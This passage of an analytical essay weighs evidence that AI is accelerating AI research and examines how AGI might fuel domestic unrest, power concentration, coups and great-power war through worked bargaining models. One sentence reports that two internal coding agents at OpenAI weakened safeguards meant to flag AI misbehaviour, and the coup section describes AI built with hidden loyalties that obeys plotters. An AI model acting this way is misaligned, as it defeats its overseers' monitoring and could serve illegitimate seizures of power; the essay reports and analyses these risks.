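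METR's main public measure, which combines scores on tasks with checkable answers, shows a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark progress, though other methods of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

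Outsiders can't check the most important part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to make. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed.

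In October, OpenAI's coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which jobs they hand over, so some of the rise might reflect better choices by people. Still, when surveyed about a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

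In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). On 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs by itself.

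These statements are compatible, because AI might contribute a great deal while each advance becomes harder to find, which would keep the overall pace level. Four releases in five weeks reflect a launch schedule more than the rate of discovery. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rested on a measured index of capability.

### The intelligence explosion

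If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement could speed up the next, an idea known as an intelligence explosion. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years' worth of progress at the current rate happens in months.

Whether that happens depends on which of two effects is larger. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the research it can do by *a*, and that the next doubling takes *b* times as much research because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and *b*/*a* is one half, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of doublings would fit into two years. If *b*/*a* is 1.25, the next ones take 15, 19 and 23 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work.

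Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, argues that the explosive case is now a live possibility. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled:

1. A model's ability comes from computing power and from better algorithms. Computing power isn't growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If they supplied half of progress earlier, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
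2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure today to perhaps ten.

Cotra admits the answer is very uncertain. Staff at Anthropic gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because the staff hadn't thought about them for long. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

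Cotra's calculation also supports the case for slower change. On this account, a tenfold gain for researchers has only doubled the pace of progress, even in a company where nearly all the work happens on computers. A hospital or a builder would presumably get less from the same help. A doubled pace is also not an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year, but AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*.

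### Fast laboratories and slow offices

AI can improve quickly while other businesses adopt it slowly, because the improvement happens inside AI companies, which are close to ideal customers for their own products. Their staff understand the tool, their work is mostly software, they can often test the result within hours, and no regulator has to approve a new way of writing code. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to a database from the 1990s, test it on old cases, retrain the staff and satisfy a regulator.

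The two sets of figures are compatible. Together they imply that the gap between what AI can do and what most firms use it for is growing. That should worry anyone counting on a gradual transition, because if something later removes the obstacles to adoption, firms will catch up with several years of progress at once and institutions will face rapid change.

AI agents might be that something. Suppose the insurer needs two years for the technical work and one for permission and persuasion. Agents that did the technical work ten times as fast would cut the total from 36 months to a little over 14. A new insurer could go faster still, because it would have no old database to convert or staff with old habits, and would mainly need a licence and customers.

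Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. A pseudonymous blogger, theahura (2026), replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that nobody has explained why AI couldn't also manage other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing any job, including management, and train AI on the recordings. This is a good argument about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't show that owners would let AI manage other AIs. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A cautious insurer would take that as a reason to keep paying supervisors, though one losing customers to a cheaper rival might not.

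That makes "decades" hard to defend as a general forecast. It is plausible for hospitals, courts and construction, where law and physical work limit the speed of change. But AI agents are getting better at removing the main obstacles to automating office work done entirely on a computer.

### What would settle it

Productivity statistics would be the most convincing evidence. US labour productivity has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, and Acemoglu's original gain would be too small to detect against that. If growth stayed above 4% for several years, including in industries unrelated to building datacentres, it would count heavily against the slow view. But agencies revise these figures for years, and the gains may lag behind adoption for the reason Jones and Tonetti give.

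Researchers could test this sooner by measuring the time from a tool's release to its wide use. They could pick a task, such as settling a simple insurance claim, and measure how long it takes half of all insurers to adopt a tool for it after the first reliable one is released. On the normal-technology view, that delay should stay long even as the models improve. If it shrinks sharply from one generation of tools to the next, agents are probably doing the work of adopting them.

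The share of tasks that AI does without supervision is likely to change first. OpenAI's 46% covers jobs that its own researchers chose to hand over, and about 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed no human contribution. We can't infer much about ordinary workplaces from either figure. A better measure would be how often staff in insurance offices, banks and hospitals accept the AI's work without checking it, tracked over a fixed list of tasks.

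## The case for conflict within countries

Slow change gives people time to retrain, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will still need them afterwards. People who expect AGI to cause conflict within countries worry mostly about losing that need, because it has given ordinary people bargaining power. Their argument has four steps:

1. States and owners have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
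2. Workers can strike, taxpayers can leave and soldiers can desert, so rulers and employers have had to offer them wages, schools and eventually votes.
3. AGI and robots could do the work and the fighting, and the companies that own them could supply the taxes.
4. Rulers and owners could then neglect everyone else, or repress them, without becoming poorer or weaker.

The second step has decent historical support. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. Carvalho adds that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and owed them protection in return. The third step is a forecast, and it depends on robots as well as software. The fourth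 describes only what rulers could get away with, so the argument still needs a reason to think they would do it.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) offers such a reason. The essays begin with a large office firm, which Drago and Laine picture as a pyramid with many junior staff at the bottom. When AI can do a junior's work for $10,000 a year, the firm first hires fewer graduates, since that is easier than firing anyone. Managers then use a recession or a bad quarter to lay people off. As AI improves, the cuts move up through management until only the top executives are left, and a few boards eventually replace them too. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative, and accept that regulation, unions or sceptical bosses could slow the others.

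They then argue that AI would make money more powerful. Today even a very rich investor struggles to hire the best people, who are rare, hard to recognise and often devoted to their own projects. Once AI can replace them, anyone who can pay for the chips can have as many brilliant engineers as they like. Work, most people's main source of influence, loses its value. Whoever was rich when the change came would probably stay ahead, because nobody could overtake them by being talented.

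The curse is a loss of incentive to invest in people. A government builds schools and honest courts partly because educated people in a well-run country pay more tax. A technology company gives its engineers free meals because they might otherwise leave. If the money comes from AI instead, these investments stop paying for themselves. Drago and Laine agree with the many people who reply that parents will always want human teachers for their children, but doubt that anyone in power would have a reason to fund the school.

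Competition could push even well-meaning governments in this direction, as Morgan MacInnes argued at Duvenaud's workshop. Drago and Laine cite a historical example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers, who ruled, could have bronze weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power spread to more people. A country that fights with AI and robots would be closer to the bronze case. A rival that spent less on its citizens could have more to spend on its army.

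Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies rose towards those levels while income tax shrank, governments would be losing their financial reason to care whether people work.

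### What oil did to governments

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Outcomes can differ greatly between oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

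The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by arguing that autocrats prefer to keep oil income but share it when they face a credible threat of revolt. This worries Drago and Laine, because a ruler could use AI surveillance to spot a rebellion early and armed drones to defeat it. On their account, Oman's sultan provided hospitals because he had reason to fear a revolt, and a future sultan with these technologies might not need to fear one.

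Research on democracy is more encouraging for rich countries. Masi and Ricciuti, in a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway fits this pattern. The economist Steinar Holden notes that it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a watchful press, when it discovered oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

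Some researchers doubt that there is a political curse. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income away from foreign companies. If they are right, the greatest danger comes when the state controls the new wealth. Private companies receive most of the income from AI today, which spreads power a little, though a government could nationalise them.

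The evidence from oil therefore suggests that AGI would do the most political harm in countries that are already badly governed, and that the United States would have some protection. But the comparison understates the danger in one respect, because no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work at all. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

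### How concentrated power could become

Power is fairly widely spread today. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, explains why AI could change this. Personal computers got smaller and cheaper, but the best AI has so far required ever larger datacentres, which few organisations can afford. The essay warns that concentrated power might be the "default path".

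In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei compares today's largest fortunes, and those AI might create, with John D. Rockefeller's. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies earning $3 trillion a year and making individuals worth trillions. A fortune of $3 trillion would equal 10% of today's US GDP, five times Rockefeller's share. Amodei believes democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that without this need a few very rich people could control policy. He benefits from the process he describes, and Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports his unease at how suddenly and accidentally the industry's leaders acquired their power.

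Wealth doesn't guarantee control, however. In 1911 the US government broke up Standard Oil, although its owner, Rockefeller, was the richest man in the country. Carvalho explains how AI companies might avoid that fate. Governments that fear falling behind a rival would exempt the companies from ordinary rules and guard them as military assets. The companies would buy up energy suppliers and chipmakers, and could raise prices once their customers had dismissed the staff who used to do the work. They could even threaten to cut off a country's access to AI, which would halt work there like a general strike.

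This part of Carvalho's argument depends on leading AI remaining hard to copy, and he accepts that it might not. Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December the best model anyone could download was only about three months behind the best public ones. A lead that short is a weak basis for a monopoly, but one could still emerge because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, and running many copies of a downloaded model takes expensive chips.

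Carvalho thinks elites could withdraw from society even if AI were cheap. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax. This seems too pessimistic, since a government can tax land and factories even if their owners sell nothing. Carvalho himself presents the collapse of democracy as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to prepare for.

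### Three routes to violence

People can lose their bargaining power without any fighting, and the gradual disempowerment of humanity by AI raises different questions from violence within a country. Those likely to start such violence differ a good deal.

| Route | Who starts it | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | People who have lost their income | The losses are large and lasting, help is inadequate, and the police and army can't or won't stop them |
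| Rivalry among the educated | Professionals who have lost their careers, or never got one | Many lose status at once, stay politically active, and find allies among poorer people and within the elite |
| Seizure of power from above | A leader, a military faction or a company | AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, it obeys the plotters, and nobody else has AI strong enough to stop them |

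### Revolt and the Citrini scenario

In February 2026, James Van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah alarmed Wall Street with a fictional memo dated June 2028. In their scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes it, AI has displaced so many office workers that US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. The displaced workers spend less, struggle with their mortgages and compete for casual jobs, which drives down other people's pay. Software companies default on their loans. Output keeps growing, but the income never reaches ordinary shoppers, so Van Geelen and Shah call this output "ghost GDP". Fortune (2026) reported that Van Geelen considered the memo a thought exercise, though investors reportedly took it seriously enough to sell shares in technology and financial firms.

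In Brady's (2026) summary of the puzzle, AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Lichtenberg reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. The standard economic objection is that all income goes to somebody. Suppose a country produces 100 units, workers receive 60 and owners 40, and everyone spends what they receive. AI then raises output to 120 but cuts wages to 40, so owners receive 80. If the owners spend all 80, whether on datacentres, houses or holidays, total demand grows by 20 even though workers spend a third less. If they leave the money idle, companies can't sell all their goods and soon make fewer. The central bank can then cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, and the government can tax or borrow the idle money and give it to households. Falling prices would also help people whose incomes hold up, although they make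 debts harder to repay.

So output can't keep growing for years without buyers. A severe recession is still possible if owners hoard, interest rates are already near zero and the government is slow to act. But the objection is mostly a reason to expect GDP to hold up, and a much weaker reason to expect workers to do well. In the example, workers are a third poorer even in a well-functioning economy of 120, and Drago and Laine likewise expect that much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers.

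Unemployment did not lead to revolt in the US when it reached 10% in October 2009 or nearly 15% in April 2020. In 2020 Congress sent out so much money that total household income rose. The Citrini figures are therefore too mild to threaten the state by themselves, and a revolt would need losses that lasted longer than the government's willingness to pay.

Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office staff before robots can replace manual workers. For some years, then, many people might be unemployed while the government still relied on human police and soldiers, some of whom would have relatives out of work. Revolt is probably most likely to succeed in those years, and could become harder afterwards. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the systems helped to suppress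 it.

### Professionals without positions

The complexity scientist Peter Turchin thinks that frustrated members of the elite are more dangerous to a state than poor people alone. In *End Times* (2023) he describes "elite overproduction", which happens when many more people want powerful or prestigious positions than a society can give them. The losers have the education, money and contacts to organise a movement. One of his examples is Hong Xiuquan, who repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations and then led the Taiping Rebellion, in which at least 20 million people died.

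AI could cause the same imbalance by removing good jobs. If 100 graduates compete for 50 good jobs and AI halves the number of jobs, the number of disappointed graduates rises from 50 to 75. Drago and Laine's pyramid suggests that this would happen first to young people who have just finished expensive degrees. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. A basic income would pay these people's rent but wouldn't make them partners in a law firm, so placating them with money would be harder than Citrini's critics might suppose.

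Turchin predicted in 2010 that American political instability would peak around 2020. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 makes this look impressive, but it is only one loosely defined prediction. His theory also requires falling living standards for most people and a government short of money, though a government that taxed booming AI companies might have plenty. The problem could also shrink within a generation if fewer students trained for professions that AI had taken over. The risk from this route is therefore greatest in the first decade or so, when people have already paid for their degrees. Carvalho, however, discusses a decline in training as a danger in itself, because it would leave people less able to compete with AI.

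### Seizure of power from above

A coup needs the cooperation of many people. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, because a small group could have AI do the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways the group might gain control of such AI. A head of state could openly deploy systems that obey only him. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a hidden loyalty. Or the group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan and to develop weapons.

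This case concerns AI that doesn't yet exist, and the third condition in the table may be hard to meet while several companies are so closely matched. The danger grows if one project pulls far ahead, for instance if its AI speeds up its own research. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, that developers build AI to refuse illegal orders, and that several branches of government have access to the strongest systems.

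A leader might use AI to stay in power without fighting. Amodei describes AI that reads a country's messages, lists everyone who disagrees with the government and stops opposition before it forms. He thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the constitution. It has never had enough staff to listen to them, but AI could transcribe and sort them all. He fears China's government most, because it already combines strong AI with mass surveillance. Next are democratic governments that turn these tools on their own people. He ranks AI companies lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

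This route seems the most serious of the three in the long run. Better AI makes revolt harder but seizing power easier, and a ruler who no longer needed human supporters would be very difficult to remove.

### The backlash of 2026

Political anger about AI began well before mass unemployment. In January Amodei thought a backlash was growing but unfocused. Much of it concerned the water that datacentres use, which he considers a false problem, and some opponents wanted to ban datacentres. He runs a company that needs many datacentres, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also warned that the hardship and inequality AI might cause could lead to civil unrest, and told billionaires that if they opposed a sensible tax they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

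AI became a prominent issue in November's midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on datacentres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

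This is better evidence of a working democracy than of approaching revolt. If AI money already controlled American politics, the industry should have done better. The new Congress, which meets in January, will be a harder test, because winning elections is easier than passing a law that costs the industry money.

### Votes and cheap peace

The simplest reply to the whole argument is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes, as the midterms illustrate. Retired people are an encouraging precedent. They can't strike and most produce little for the market, yet rich democracies pay them generous pensions that politicians are afraid to cut. The precedent is imperfect, because workers expect to retire and so have their own reasons to protect pensions. Drago and Laine themselves list votes among the reasons powerful people care about everyone else, and think democracy is probably necessary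 to escape the curse. Carvalho would strengthen democracy by choosing some legislators by lot, since nobody can buy influence over a candidate before a random draw.

Another reply is that a rich state can easily afford to keep the public content, but a selfish ruling group would do so only if refusing cost it more. Suppose the group has an income of 100, and keeping the public content costs 20. Refusing would cost 15 in strikes and carry a one-in-ten chance of a revolt in which the group loses everything, for an expected cost of 15 + 10 = 25, so the group would pay. AI then triples the group's income to 300 and makes strikes harmless. If the chance of revolt stays at one in ten, the expected cost of refusing rises to 30, and the group has more reason to pay than before. But if surveillance cuts that chance to one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to 3, and the group would no longer pay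 the 20.

In general, a selfish group pays to keep people content when *c* < *s* + *pY*, where *c* is the cost of doing so, *s* the cost of strikes, *p* the chance of losing power by refusing, and *Y* the group's income. Once strikes are harmless, the group in the example stops paying if *p* falls below about 7%. Growth makes these payments more affordable, but a group that is safe from its own people has no selfish reason to make them.

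Elections can keep *p* high without violence, because a government that neglects most of its voters is likely to lose office, however good its surveillance. The two replies therefore depend on each other, and both fail if a leader can cancel or rig the vote. Many wealthy people would also pay out of decency. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but this depends on their goodwill and gives the recipients no power.

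Rivalry with other states could still discourage a government from paying to keep the peace at home. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay its citizens might fall behind one that didn't. In the example, keeping citizens content costs less than 7% of the ruling group's income, which a country safe from rivals could easily afford. But a government might prefer to spend the money on chips if it believed a few months' lead in AI would decide the next war.

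## The case for war between great powers

People who think AGI could bring war between great powers, usually the United States and China, mostly have in mind what political scientists call preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects a rival to be stronger later. A government that believes even a short lead in AI would decide the next war may want to fight before its rival gets that lead. They also worry that governments will misjudge each other's AI, panic about their nuclear weapons, leave too many decisions to machines in a crisis, or fight over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

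### Why states fight when both would rather not

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever terms they end up with. Some wars happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the spoils while their soldiers suffer the harm. But Fearon found two convincing reasons why sensible governments that weigh the losses might still fight. First, states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have a motive to bluff. Second, some bargains fail because one side can't credibly promise to keep them once it has grown stronger, which is called a commitment problem. He found a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing, and Powell (2006) later argued that those cases are commitment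 problems too.

A rising state would promise its neighbour permanently generous terms, because it doesn't want a war while it is still weak. But no court can enforce a great power's promises, and both states know that the rising one will be able to demand more in a few years. On Fearon's account, the declining state may therefore attack because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or misunderstands the other.

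### An example with numbers

Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth and influence now, and another 100 in each of two later periods. If they fight, each side loses 10 units in total, and the winner takes everything from then on. The states are equally strong today, so each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 units from a war now. Both would do better with an even split, which would give them 150 each by avoiding the 20 units lost to fighting.

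Now suppose one state knows that its chance of winning will drop to 0.1 after this period. There will be 200 units left by then, and its rival could expect to gain 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from a war. Whatever the rival has promised, it won't settle for less than 170, which leaves the declining state at most 30. Even if the rival gives up all 100 units this period, the best peace it can credibly offer is worth 100 + 30 = 130. The declining state fights because war now is worth 140.

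The rival would also have preferred a deal to war. If it had promised 100 units now and 25 in each later period, the deal would have left it with 150, while the war leaves it with 140. But once it had grown strong, it would have received 150 by keeping the promise and 170 by breaking it.

If the declining state's odds drop only to 0.4, its rival could get just 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 by fighting later. That leaves up to 90, the best credible peace is worth 190, and the declining state doesn't fight. (The rival wouldn't really give away that much, since it could get 140 by fighting today. But both would accept any deal worth between 140 and 160 to the declining state.)

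Speed matters too, as the middle row below shows.

| Declining state's chance of winning in each period | Value of war now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.4 | 140 | 190 | Peace |
| 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1 | 140 | 170 | Peace |
| 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.1 | 140 | 130 | War |

A state whose chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 in two steps ends up as weak as one whose chance falls that far at once. But in the second period its rival could get only 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 by fighting, so the declining state can still demand up to 70 of the remaining 200.

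If the damage from war exceeded 15 for each side, even the state in the bottom row would keep the peace, and a nuclear war would do vastly more damage than that.

But three periods is a short time, and a longer one makes costs less of a restraint. In Fearon's own model the periods never end, and the declining state attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ is its chance later, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, measured as a multiple of the total prize the two states divide each period. δ is how much states value the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the declining state attacks unless war would cost it more than 31 times one period's prize. Because a permanent loss can justify even a very costly war, anyone who tells a government that an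 AI lead would last forever also gives its rivals a reason to fight.

### Which state is dangerous

Rising powers have the most to gain from waiting. Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that the states which start major wars are typically dominant military powers that expect a steep decline. A standard example, which Fearon also uses, is Germany in 1914. German leaders saw Russia's army growing. Even without invading anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was fragile. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise wasn't worth making because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon doesn't think this problem caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it did make them more willing to risk war.

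The numbers support Copeland's view that a dominant state facing decline has the most reason to attack. Suppose such a state's chance of winning will fall from 0.9 to 0.5. This is the same drop of 0.4 as in the bottom row of the table, where the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1. War now is worth 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 to the dominant state, and the best credible peace is worth 210, so it would lose 50 by keeping the peace. The state in the bottom row, which has less to defend, would lose only 10.

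By this argument, the country leading in AGI is at least as worrying as the one behind it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, though they thought both were unlikely. That seems fair, and not every declining power fights. The Soviet Union lost ground quickly in the 1980s and gave up its empire.

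The risk also depends on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the RAND research on when preventive attacks would be most likely. Leaders would have to expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the danger would be greater if they also expected rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind can expect to catch up. Clark points out that government advisers could make leaders more willing to attack by explaining how powerful AGI might be.

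### How quickly growth could shift power

AGI could shift the economic balance between countries faster than Germany feared it would shift in 1914. If one economy grew by 30% a year and another by 3%, the first would grow about tenfold relative to the second in ten years, doubling its relative size about every three years. China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades after 1980, while the American economy grew by about 3%. At those rates, China's economy took more than ten years to double relative to America's, which gave the two countries time to adjust to each other.

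No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for a decade, and one that did would still have to turn its output into military power by building weapons and learning to use them. But the Trump administration presents AI as something that could separate countries on this scale, and officials in Beijing can read what it publishes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published in January, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations pulled away from everyone else, and discusses laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

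Such a gap could close or widen. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated two competing economies thousands of times under different assumptions. In some runs, the follower copied the leader's technology and the lead faded. In others, better AI led to wider use, which brought profits and useful data, and the leader spent the profits on more chips. A modest early lead then grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without an intelligence explosion. The paper also found that the follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. The model is about economic competition, but a general could easily conclude that bombing datacentres would also achieve more if done early.

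### A promise that Beijing couldn't rely on

The United States could try to calm its rivals by promising not to exploit its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suppose that America gets AI powerful enough to threaten another country's survival, and ask why that country would believe it was safe. They see two obstacles to convincing it.

The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may look large now but small later. A penalty of $1 trillion is about 3% of American output today, but it would be 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times bigger. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break the promise and pay the penalty.

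The second is that governments change. A president who sincerely promises restraint leaves office within eight years, and may become less restrained before then as total dominance comes within reach. Fearon's model is more pessimistic in one way, because it produces war even when motives never change. Patell and Guest add the possibility of changing motives as another reason for distrust.

They think peace is more likely if the rival isn't sure what is coming. China's leaders might doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that America is about to get one, or that America would use it to destroy them. Suppose the state in the worked example thinks its odds will either drop to 0.1 or stay even. If they stay even, the best credible peace is worth 210, so the state would fight only if it put the chance of the drop above 87.5%. Intelligence agencies are rarely that confident about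 events two years away. But the example treats defeat as a fixed loss, and a government that feared for its survival might act on much weaker evidence.

### Strength that nobody can count

War can break out because it is unclear who would win today, even though uncertainty about the future tends to delay it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet analysts could count missiles and bombers from satellite photographs, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting". Measurements of what models can do are rough and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each decide that it was ahead.

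In the example, if both states believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 units from a war. Together they would demand 340 units, but there are only 300. Even if each state believed its chance was 54%, they could not reach a deal.

Talking doesn't easily fix this. In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew beforehand from good intelligence and recent reforms that it could fight Russia on better terms than the Russians imagined. The Tsar refused to make real concessions because he thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. Japan couldn't convince the Russians by announcing how good its army was, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with an AI that could break into a rival's command systems would find it even harder to prove its strength, because the rival would fix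 the weakness once it saw the attack demonstrated.

Secrecy at AI companies adds to the problem. Even METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence on Anthropic's progress. Spies may learn more than the public, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that American laboratories won't be secure enough to stop China following their technical progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that what spies learn would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. I expect the lack of a clear threshold to prevent some deliberate wars, but it could also make a crisis more dangerous, since neither side would know what the other would treat as intolerable.

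### Nuclear weapons and less time to decide

Nuclear powers keep the peace partly because neither can destroy all of the other's weapons in a single strike. Some analysts fear that AI could change this by tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers from their faint traces, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. They worry that this could lead to pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first brings an advantage. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

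If striking first gives either state a 70% chance of winning the 300 units, each can expect 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200 from a surprise attack. No division of 300 gives both of them 200, so any agreement leaves at least one tempted to attack. Normally the prospect of devastating nuclear retaliation removes the temptation, but a state that believed it could disarm its rival completely would no longer expect retaliation.

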